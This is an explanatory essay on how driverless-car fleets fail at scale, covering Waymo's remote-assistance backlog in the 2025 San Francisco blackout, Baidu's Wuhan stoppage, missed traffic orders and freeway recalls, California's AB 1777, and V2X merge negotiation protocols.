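On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights there went dark. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of that day, says its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns in order of arrival, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm the decision before crossing. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

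This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up. Cars stood at junctions while they waited for responses, which added to the congestion. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said that the cars had handled the early stages of the blackout and that the delays grew as it continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

The most detailed record of the effects is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with a state regulator on 13 February.

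| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters have to move it to let other units in. |
| About 3 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for first responders. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo blocks its way. |
| 5:28 p.m. | Staff ask Waymo to move the car in front of the ambulance. |
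| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move another car, which is blocking a unit on its way to a fire. Ten minutes later, a dispatcher is still on hold. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends service. Staff call again about the ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of driverless cars causing problems. |

Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totalling two hours and 36 minutes. One call took 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. Six months earlier, during an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response, and the mayor had to step in then too.

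Waymo told the March hearing that it had not suspended service sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the company should have stopped as soon as its cars got into difficulty. He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure". The peak in reports after 5:55 p.m. supports the case for an earlier suspension, because once new trips ended, cars still had to find somewhere to park or drive back to a depot past more dark signals.

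### What the city and Waymo counted

Waymo told the regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, an average of almost two per car. Some accounts mistook the number of stoppages for the number of vehicles. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, made the same mistake in its summary of the hearing.

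In 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on without being retrieved. The remaining 4% would be about 64 cases. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders moved a car twice, which also totals 64 if the two counts do not overlap. However, the city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car, and the city believes this is an undercount because emergency crews had more urgent work than recording them.

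The 96% figure does not reflect how long the cars stood still. A car that blocked a street for 40 minutes before driving away counts as a success, as does one that left after three minutes. Waymo treats the duration and location of the stoppages as confidential, so the city could not check how many were near fire stations or bus routes.

Waymo also points out that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If most of the long stoppages happened at dark signals, there was roughly one long stoppage for every four or five successful crossings, which is a high rate for a manoeuvre the cars were designed to handle.

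The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The city concedes in the filing that it cannot easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, which by itself raised emergency calls by about 40%. The delays to the ambulance and the fire units are the strongest evidence, because dispatchers recorded which cars were in the way.

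### How a help desk falls behind

A simple model shows how such a backlog can form. Suppose *N* cars share *c* assistants, an answer takes *s* minutes, and each car asks again *Z* minutes after its last answer. The assistants can give at most *c*/*s* answers a minute. Once they are all busy, each car gets an answer every *Ns*/*c* minutes. It spends *Z* of those minutes driving and the rest standing still, so:

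response time = *Ns*/*c* − *Z*

Suppose there are 829 cars and 70 assistants, and each car sends a new request five minutes after receiving its last answer. The response time in the table is the time from the request to the end of the answer.

| Time per answer | Response time | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 39 |
| 30 seconds | 55 seconds | 129 |
| 1 minute | 6.8 minutes | 479 |
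| 2 minutes | 18.7 minutes | 654 |

A lasting queue forms once an answer takes longer than about 28 seconds. Beyond that point, every extra second per answer adds about 12 seconds (829/70) to the response time. If the answer time rises fourfold, from 30 seconds to two minutes, cars wait 20 times as long. A jam could itself slow the answers, because an assistant probably needs more time to judge a crowded junction than an empty street.

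Apart from the number of cars, these inputs are assumptions. Waymo told the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, but they served about 3,000 cars across the country, so they would not all have been free for San Francisco. On the other hand, the 829 cars may not all have been in the area at the same time, and many crossed dark signals without asking for help. The last row is far worse than what happened. It implies 35 answers a minute, each ending a stop of nearly 19 minutes, or 2,100 long stoppages an hour. Waymo recorded 1,593 in 11 hours, so the real overload must have been much milder or much shorter.

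### Wuhan and the loss of a connection

A fleet can also stop because its cars lose contact with the company. In June 2022, dozens of driverless cars run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped in San Francisco after losing contact with a company server, WIRED reported at the time.

The largest suspected case happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 cars stopped, a traffic police officer said in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, although online videos showed that other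 vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

One passenger's car stopped on an elevated ring road, and a 20-minute trip took him nearly two hours. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that after about half an hour the car played a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems was a more likely cause than a fault in the driving software. The passenger's account fits that explanation. He said his car left the main carriageway once the emergency help system responded, so it could still drive.

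The cause remains unconfirmed. Police said only that they suspected a system failure, and FintecDaily (2026), a Chinese financial news site, noted in September that Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed. On an earnings call in May, Baidu's chief executive mentioned "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" but did not name Wuhan, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). Other companies therefore cannot check whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

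The stoppage affected those companies anyway. Bloomberg reported in late April that China had stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles. According to *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (Parashuraman, 2026), the halt prevented companies from adding robotaxis, starting pilot projects or expanding into more cities, though Reuters could not verify Bloomberg's report. Some cities gradually resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June, according to another Bloomberg story, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (The Star, 2026).

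Apollo Go was operating again in three Wuhan districts by 3 August, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). FintecDaily described the return as limited to outlying areas with simpler traffic. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reports that in October the carmaker Xpeng announced a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou. The freeze has ended, but the public still does not know what went wrong.

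Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, after the company had changed how its cars handle power cuts. Crowds were leaving a fireworks display in the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge, and the bridge was closed. Some of the cars ran out of power, and crews had to tow several away. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), but it is not clear whether the cars lost their connections too. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Koopman told the station that a car without communications cannot get help, and that even with working communications, a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once.

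### Data centres that leave the grid together

Investigators have traced a similar failure in much more detail on the American power grid. On 10 July 2024, data centres using about 1,500 megawatts disconnected themselves almost together, roughly as if a large power station's worth of demand had vanished. NERC's *Incident Review*, by the organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reconstructs the sequence:

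1. A protective device failed on a high-voltage line and caused a short circuit. The grid's automatic protection isolated the line within 42 milliseconds.
2. Other automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line, with three attempts from each end. The fault was permanent, so the voltage dipped again with each attempt, six times in 82 seconds altogether.
3. Some data centres had controls that counted these dips. Typically, after three within a minute, the controls switched the building to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand.
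4. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand disappeared at that moment and stayed away for hours.

The reconnection attempts and the counting rule each made sense alone. Trying again quickly restores a line after a temporary fault, and switching to backup power protects computers from an unstable supply. But the designers of one had not allowed for the other, and many data centres had similar settings. An electrical engineer who designs such systems argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that no individual setting was wrong. He thinks the sites disconnected together because the industry had copied designs from site to site.

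The grid withstood the 2024 event with only small rises in frequency and voltage. A larger event followed in Virginia on 22 July 2026, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. After a line failed, 2,970 megawatts of data-centre demand disconnected, and the resulting voltage disturbance led another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Similarly, a stopped robotaxi can hold up the one behind it, which then also has a problem to report.

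Six days before the Virginia event, the federal energy regulator had ordered NERC to write binding standards for data centres. PJM expects that in 2027 data centres will be required to stay connected through brief disturbances. The equivalent for a robotaxi would be to keep driving, or at least get out of the way, when it briefly loses contact. The comparison has limits, since a data centre that stays connected mainly risks damaging its own equipment, whereas a car that carries on after misjudging a junction could kill someone.

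### When a stopped car counts as safe

A driverless car that cannot continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. The term comes from J3016, the engineering standard that also defines the levels of driving automation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition needs a minimum standard for how safe the stopped state has to be. Without one, a company can say that a car stopped in the middle of a junction has reached a minimal risk condition.

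Smith connects this to the difference between a level 4 system, which has to deal with its own difficulties, and a level 3 system, which can rely on a person to take over. He would call a robotaxi level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote assistance. If it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he considers level 3 arguably more accurate. On this view, a company could not present its cars as level 4 if they needed an assistant to get them out of a traffic lane.

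Some in the industry see stopping in place as correct behaviour. FintecDaily cites an unnamed insider who thought that the Wuhan cars had probably triggered a safety self-check and stopped by design. He compared this to the San Francisco blackout, saying that local rules there required Waymo's cars to have such a strategy. The argument for stopping in place is strongest for a car whose sensors or steering no longer work properly, because trying to reach the kerb could be more dangerous than standing still.

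The case for stopping in the lane is much weaker when a car has only lost its connection or is waiting for an answer. Such a car can still drive, and stopping in a traffic lane on a ring road exposes its passengers to a collision from behind. Zhu said that the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over. A useful minimum requirement would therefore depend on what had failed. It would also have to allow for streets with no free space at the kerb, since that space runs out sooner when a hundred cars need to pull over.

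### Cars that block each other

Smith was struck by images from the blackout of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If three are stopped in a row, answering requests from the second and third achieves nothing until the first has moved. Assistants who take requests in order of arrival could spend several minutes on cars that cannot move. Smith suspects this is hard to avoid under an approach that treats each car as independent, because someone first has to work out which car is holding up the rest.

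Before Waymo published its explanation, he also suggested, in what he called speculation, that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone. Waymo's later account confirmed the backlog but not its cause. The company has since told the city that it created a triage system.

Triage can help even if it does not shorten the average wait. With 70 assistants who each take two minutes, one becomes free every 1.7 seconds on average. If a car blocking an ambulance went to the head of the queue, it could therefore get its answer in about two minutes, instead of the 19 minutes in the model. But the operator has to know about the ambulance, and on 20 December the operator depended on telephone calls for that information while dispatchers were on hold.

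### Fewer requests, more assistants or fewer cars

To avoid a queue altogether when answers take two minutes, one of the model's other inputs would have to change by a large factor.

| Input | In the model | Needed to avoid a queue |
|---|---|---|
| Time between a car's requests | 5 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Assistants | 70 | 237 |
| Cars on the road | 829 | 245 |

Cars ask for help less often if they can handle more situations themselves. Waymo has given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Making cars more self-reliant is the most valuable remedy because it also works when the network or the help desk does not. But it removes the safeguard of confirmation checks, and Waymo has not published how often those checks had prevented a mistake. It also covers only situations that the engineers have foreseen,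 and the Presidio jam happened without a citywide blackout.

More assistants would help with any kind of problem, as long as the cars can still contact them. Keeping three times as many on duty would be expensive, since most would have little to do on an ordinary day. A Waymo manager told the hearing that the company can add assistants when demand rises, but the company declined to say when it would have more capacity. In a sudden blackout, extra staff would have to start work within minutes.

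Withdrawing cars early reduces the number of requests without extra staff, and an operator can do it before it understands the cause of a problem. Waymo sent its cars back to the depots in waves, which avoided having hundreds of them on the same streets at once. NERC recommends similar care when data centres reconnect, because a sudden return of demand can also disrupt the grid. Early withdrawal leaves some passengers without a ride. During the blackout, at least one train station was closed, so people who would have taken a robotaxi had fewer alternatives than usual. An operator could reduce the disruption by finishing trips already under way while it takes empty cars off the road.

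San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet and service area. Companies would have to consult local agencies, disclose the number, length and location of stoppages, and test the plans in joint exercises, on the road if necessary. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have likewise called for plans that assume lost communications and too few assistants and recovery crews. Exercises would be particularly useful because companies and cities could discover problems such as an unanswered hotline before an emergency. (California has since required operators to put first responders through to a person within 30 seconds.)

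Adding assistants in proportion to the fleet would not be enough. In the model, doubling both cars and assistants leaves the response time unchanged but puts twice as many stopped cars on the same streets. In March 2026, Waymo had about one assistant for every 43 cars. At that ratio, the 20,000 cars it plans to have by the end of 2027 would need about 470 assistants, and a blackout in one large city could still produce more requests than all of them could answer promptly.

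## Temporary traffic orders that vehicles miss or misread

During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers who needed Waymo to move its cars spent much of the evening on hold. Temporary orders like theirs are a normal part of traffic control. A police officer may wave cars through a red light, a road crew may close a lane with cones, or a fire chief may clear a street, and these orders override the map and the signals. Human drivers have to obey them and usually do, but a driverless car can obey only if the order reaches its software in a form it recognises.

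### Detecting, ranking and remembering an order

A self-driving car has to detect a temporary traffic order and judge whether the person giving it has the authority. It then has to give the order priority over the map, the signal and its planned route, and act while there is still room to respond. It also has to remember the order, because an officer who holds up a hand and then turns to face the cross street has not released the cars that stopped.

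Ranking is difficult because the car is rarely certain that a closure it detects is real. Let *p* be the probability that it is real, *F* the loss from obeying a false closure, and *M* the loss from ignoring a real one. Obeying leads to a smaller loss on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If entering a work zone is 1,000 times as bad as a needless detour, the car should obey whenever the probability of a closure is above 0.1%. On a freeway, however, obeying may mean braking hard in front of fast traffic. If that is 100 times as bad as a detour, the threshold rises to about 9%, and a car that puts the chance of a closure at 5% will drive in. These ratios are invented, but they show why it helps to slow down early, which does little harm if there is no closure and gives the sensors more time.

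### The paths an order can take

| Path | What has to work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cones, signs and arrow boards | The car recognises them and works out which lane they close | It misses a sign at a ramp, or treats a gap between cones as a way through |
| An officer's hand signals | The car recognises the gesture and who is making it | A lorry blocks the view, or the gesture is for another driver |
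| Patrol cars slowing the traffic | The car infers that nobody may pass | It treats the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake |
| A phone call to the fleet operator | Someone answers, finds the right car and can move it | The caller waits on hold, or the car does not respond to remote assistance |
| An electronic message to the fleet operator | Staff or software turn it into an area that the fleet avoids | Nobody acts on it in time, or a car inside the area is already stuck |
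| A machine-readable feed of closures | The road agency publishes the closure and keeps it up to date | The crew starts early, moves the cones or finishes late |

Emergency crews often have to try several of these methods in turn, which takes people away from the emergency. According to SFMTA, San Francisco firefighters first walk up to the car and try hand signals. If that fails, they try to reach the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. A company representative then tries to reposition the car remotely. If that fails too, the company may release control so that a firefighter can move the car. The problem also occurs outside blackouts and in other cities. KQED mentions a Waymo that blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026.

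### Closed freeway lanes

Failures in freeway work zones are the best documented, because Waymo had to report them to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The spring events in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). For the autumn events, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises Waymo's later filing, and *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the incidents of 5 and 6 November.

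| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, Waymos drive past ramp closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles closures. |
| 18 May | Seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software on its driverless cars and starts returning them to freeways on 25 June. |
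| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo records eight incidents in closed freeway lanes. |
| 5 November | Three Waymos enter an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. |
| 6 November | A Waymo tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. |
| 9 November | Waymo records three more closed-lane incidents. |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. |

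According to NHTSA's report, the cars in the spring incidents failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The June software was supposed to correct both problems, and it also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a work zone. Waymo added ways to identify planned closures in advance and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered one.

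Bay Area freeway rides took longer to return. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected them in the first days of August. The incidents began again two months later. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, before the new software, and 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, after it. The fleet had grown between the two periods, so a fair comparison would need the freeway mileage for both. The update may have reduced the rate of incidents, but it did not eliminate them.

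Waymo said that the incidents on Highway 101 involved no collisions or injuries. That matters less than it would for an ordinary driving error, because a closure protects people who work on the assumption that no traffic will come, and a car that enters makes the closure unreliable even if it hits no one.

### A police traffic break and an officer out of view

The incident on Interstate 280 involved a traffic break, with no cones or closed lane. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, where crews can remove debris or deal with a crash. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California but slowed down the first time, because it was clear that drivers should not overtake a police car swerving with its lights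 on.

The Waymo tried to overtake and, according to Rivers, drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Overtaking a slow vehicle is normally reasonable, but here the slow vehicle's movement was itself the traffic order.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports another failure, a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo followed the officer's directions at first, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. NHTSA's notice describes a defect in which the car stops for a hand signal but may not stay stopped, according to *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet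 界面. Software that looks for a gesture from moment to moment has to be programmed to treat the instruction as still in force when the officer is out of sight, as a driver would if a bus blocked the view.

The defect affected software older than an update of 17 September. Waymo finished updating its cars about seven weeks later, on 6 November.

School buses pose a similar problem, because a bus driver who turns on the flashing red lights is ordering traffic to stop. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymos from passing buses with their red lights flashing. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update. Together with the freeway incidents, this is good evidence that a company's announcement of a fix does not establish that its cars will obey.

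### The freeway restriction and the recalls

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department explaining that the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV's order against driverless freeway trips covers both the permit to carry passengers and the permit to test without a driver. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist in the car and operate as before on other streets.

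The order became public on 17 November, six days after it took effect. By then Waymo had also paused freeway driving in other states. Potter lists five areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for junctions where a person directs traffic. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. According to the junction recall, Waymo had already completed a software update to fix the problem. The remedy for the other recall so far is to keep the vehicles off freeways, and Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

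The California restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Potter says the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has set no timetable. A traffic break would be a demanding test, because engineers can train a car on footage of the one on Interstate 280 without improving how it handles other kinds of orders it hasn't encountered.

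### What California's AB 1777 requires

A better driving system would reduce the number of orders a car misses. California has also tried to give officials a way to reach the company directly. AB 1777, a state law from 2024 whose main duties took effect on 1 July 2026, and the DMV's rules under it set four requirements for cars without a driver:

- The company must staff a telephone line that puts first responders through to a person within 30 seconds.
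- Each car must have a voice link through which officials standing nearby can talk to a remote human operator.
- Emergency officials can send the company an electronic message that marks out an area. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area.
- A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company.

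An ordinary traffic ticket needs a driver, but the notice does not. It imposes no fine, but it gives the DMV a record on which it can act through the company's permit. The November restriction shows how much that power can matter.

The 30-second rule covers only how quickly a company answers a call, so a company could comply every time and still leave a fire engine waiting. A San Francisco fire official told the March 2026 hearing that remote operators sometimes can't move a car even when firefighters get through to them, according to KQED.

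Two minutes is fast for an organisation, but a car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers more than two miles in that time. An electronic order will therefore often come too late for the cars nearest to a new hazard, which still have to recognise the officer or the cones. The order mainly helps cars farther away. It also suits a fixed area better than a traffic break, which moves along the road with the patrol car.

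There is little evidence that companies comply with the requirements to answer within 30 seconds and redirect their fleets within two minutes. The DMV cited the incursions to justify its November restriction, but they don't show whether companies meet these time limits. Response times from real emergencies would be the best evidence, but cities may have to fight to get them, since Waymo claimed that the details of its stoppages in the blackout were confidential.

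### "Avoid the area" notices

San Francisco was sending electronic notices to driverless-car companies before the law required them to act on the notices, including several during the emergency of 8 June 2025. During the blackout, the city sent "avoid the area" messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. about a fire near Grant Avenue, but a Waymo still blocked the street and delayed a fire unit.

SFMTA does not establish whether the car on Grant Avenue drove in after the first message or was already stuck there. This matters because a message can keep a moving car out but cannot free one that is waiting for remote assistance.

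At the hearing in March, the city's emergency management and fire departments recommended connecting their notices to Waymo's software so that the cars would stay out of emergency zones. Waymo's manager for incident response said he could not commit to that at the meeting, though the company was willing to discuss it. Since July the company has had to act on official electronic orders and respond within two minutes, but it could do this without a direct connection. If an employee has to read each message and enter the area into the software by hand, the process could fail when the help desk is overloaded.

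### Work-zone data feeds

Most road works are planned, so a car could know about them before it sets out. The US Department of Transportation has sponsored a common format for this, the Work Zone Data Exchange. A road agency publishes a file that software can read, with the location of each work zone, its start and end times, which lanes are closed and whether workers are present. A fleet operator can then route its cars around the closure, and a route planner can use the same file. (Roadside equipment can also broadcast closures by V2X radio.)

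The Phoenix incidents in April are the strongest case for such feeds. The closures were planned, so advance information could have kept the cars off the ramps even though their sensors failed and they drove past the signs. A feed would not help with a traffic break that police start without warning.

Feeds also depend on people to keep them accurate. A contractor may have permission to close a lane from 9 p.m. but put out the cones at 8:40, or close a different lane from the one planned. The format therefore lets agencies mark whether someone has verified a time or position, and equipment such as a connected arrow board can report its own location. Even so, a car should use the feed only to become more cautious. If its software treated a missing entry as evidence that the road was open, one forgotten update could lead a whole fleet to drive into a closed lane.

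### Should electronic orders be binding?

The case for binding orders rests largely on how companies have responded to voluntary ones. SFMTA wrote that companies cooperate best with local agencies while a permit decision is pending, and it asked the state to make cooperation mandatory. An electronic order can also reach every car in a fleet at once, and the same message could go to several companies. Without such an order, firefighters would have to deal with one car at a time, which would be unworkable in an earthquake, when evacuation routes must be kept clear.

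Mistakes and misuse are also more serious when an electronic order reaches many vehicles at once. Someone who pretends to direct traffic can mislead the cars at one junction, but someone who gains access to a city's dispatch system could clear a district of robotaxis or send hundreds of them towards the same few exits. A mistake in drawing the area could do the same. If nobody cancels an order after the emergency, people inside the area cannot get a ride, which could endanger those without a car in an evacuation. Police could also use an order to keep robotaxis, and their cameras, away from a protest.

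These worries don't justify letting the company decide whether to obey, since a company that has just received an urgent message is badly placed to investigate it. Better safeguards are to verify the sender, give every order an expiry time and publish a record afterwards. Orders can also conflict. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if police divert it onto a highway where it is not allowed to drive. Under the California restriction, a Waymo in that position would have to disobey either the officer or the DMV, unless the rules established in advance which took priority.

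Britain assigns more of the work to public authorities. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows ministers to require road authorities to supply their traffic orders, including temporary ones, as standard digital data. Before the government permits a driverless passenger service, it must consult the emergency services and road authorities that the service is likely to affect substantially. The act leaves many of the operator's duties to regulations and permit conditions, so California's two-minute rule is more specific about what a company must do once an emergency has begun.

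## Messages between vehicles and infrastructure

California's electronic orders travel from an official to a company and then to its fleet. Two cars from different companies that meet at a narrow gap usually have no link. V2X radio can provide one by carrying short messages directly between vehicles, and between vehicles and roadside equipment, over a few hundred metres. These messages can also give a car information that its sensors cannot, such as the position of a pedestrian behind a parked van or when a red light will change.

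### What the messages contain

| Message | Sender | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Basic safety message (in Europe, cooperative awareness message) | Vehicle | Position, speed and direction, up to ten times a second |
| Signal phase and timing | Roadside radio at a junction | Which signals are green now, and when each should next change |
| Map | Roadside radio at a junction | Positions of lanes and stop lines, and which signal applies to each lane |
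| Manoeuvre message | Vehicle or roadside equipment | A planned path, or a request, reply or cancellation |

A car needs the map to interpret the signal timing. The timing message might report that signal 4 will turn green in 14 seconds, and the map links signal 4 to the left-turn lane. A car 150 metres away at 50 km/h would arrive after 11 seconds and have to stop. If it slowed to 39 km/h straight away, it would arrive as the light turns green.

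Sending vehicles the time of the next signal change works best when signals follow a fixed timetable. A controller that responds to detectors may extend a green light because another car has arrived, so it can send only the earliest and latest times of the next change.

### Four levels of cooperation

SAE International's engineering standard J3216 divides cooperation into four classes. Its latest revision is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025).

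| Class | What the sender provides | Example | Who decides what the receiver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sharing status | Its position and what it detects | Roadside equipment reports a pedestrian near a crossing | The receiver |
| B: sharing intent | Its own plan | A car announces a lane change | The receiver |
| C: seeking agreement | A plan that involves others | Two cars settle who goes first at a merge | Sender and receiver together |
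| D: prescribing action | An instruction | A road authority directs cars through a merge | The sender |

Sharing intent is enough for two cars on an unmarked road, but at a narrow gap both might announce that they are going first. Deng, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Negotiation*, point out that a car limited to sharing status and intent cannot reject another car's plan. Class C lets a car refuse the plan or propose another.

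Class D works more like a traffic light. According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, class D depends on a prior understanding that the receiver will obey, and the receiver does not have to consent each time. A pedestrian with a suitable device, or a car with a human driver, can take part in classes A and B but not D, because the device does not control what the person does.

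### A negotiated merge, step by step

Suppose car A is stuck behind a lorry and needs to move into the next lane, where car B is approaching from behind. In *When Cooperation Should End*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) describe a full protocol for this situation, developed by a Spanish university and Toyota. They tested it on motorway lane changes, but a car joining from a slip road could use the same steps.

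1. Both cars broadcast their planned paths for the next few seconds, at least once a second. A's software predicts that a lane change would help, that B is in the way, and that B could make room without harsh braking.
2. A sends a request every 0.1 seconds. It contains both cars' identifiers, a number for the manoeuvre, the time the request began and the intended finish.
3. B sends an acceptance every 0.1 seconds, or refuses by continuing to broadcast its own plan.
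4. A confirms. B then slows by 2 metres per second over one second and holds the lower speed.
5. A changes lane once the gap is large enough, if the move is still safe and useful.
6. If A no longer has a reason to change lanes, it sends a cancellation instead. B stops making room and must send its next message within 0.1 seconds, so that A has proof that the cancellation arrived.

The cars have one second to agree and at most eight seconds for the whole process. Compared with holding its original speed, B's slowdown widens the gap by about 9 metres after five seconds and 15 metres after eight.

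### When a reply is lost or late

Losing one message rarely matters, since the sender repeats it ten times a second. If each message independently had a 20% chance of being lost, all ten sent in a given second would be lost about once in ten million times. However, the losses may not be independent, because a lorry between two cars could block all ten.

| Messages that never arrive | Car A | Car B |
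|---|---|---|
| Requests | Gives up after one second | Drives on as planned |
| Acceptances | Gives up after one second | Waits for a confirmation, then gives up |
| Confirmations | Waits for a gap that does not open, then gives up | Gives up after one second without having slowed |
| Cancellations | Stays in its lane | May hold its lower speed until the time limit |

Both cars count the one-second limit from the start time in the request, so they should time out at the same moment if their clocks agree. The manoeuvre number prevents A from mistaking a late acceptance for the answer to a newer request. As *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (2022) explains, a vehicle may take part in several negotiations at once, so it needs the number to tell them apart.

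More confirmations cannot make the agreement certain. After A confirms, it cannot be sure that B received the confirmation unless B acknowledges it, and then B cannot be sure that the acknowledgement arrived. However many messages they exchange, the sender of the last one cannot be sure it arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and no protocol over an unreliable link can solve it.

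Each car therefore needs a safe plan that does not depend on the answer. In the lane change, A can stay behind the lorry until it detects a real gap. On a slip road, it has to be able to stop before the road ends. At 90 km/h, braking at 3 metres per second squared takes 104 metres, and waiting one second for a reply takes another 25, so A has to send its first request at least 130 metres before the end.

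FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) includes the same principle in its definition of class C, which requires every vehicle to drive competently whatever the others do. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli, 2020) distinguishes safety (nothing bad ever happens) from liveness (something good eventually happens). In the merge, the independent plan provides safety, and the time limits help with liveness by freeing both cars to try again.

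### What negotiation gains

Much of the benefit seems to come from sharing plans before any vehicle makes a request. In *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (2025), Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues simulated coordinated lane changes on a six-lane motorway. They compared a baseline in which cars assumed that their neighbours would hold their current speed with an alternative in which cars had nearly exact information about their neighbours' plans.

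| Vehicles per km of lane | Prediction | Successes per vehicle per hour | Failures per vehicle per hour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Constant speed | 4.1 | 3.1 | 57% |
| 15 | Shared plans | 4.4 | 0.7 | 85% |
| 25 | Constant speed | 5.1 | 5.2 | 41% |
| 25 | Shared plans | 6.2 | 1.6 | 79% |

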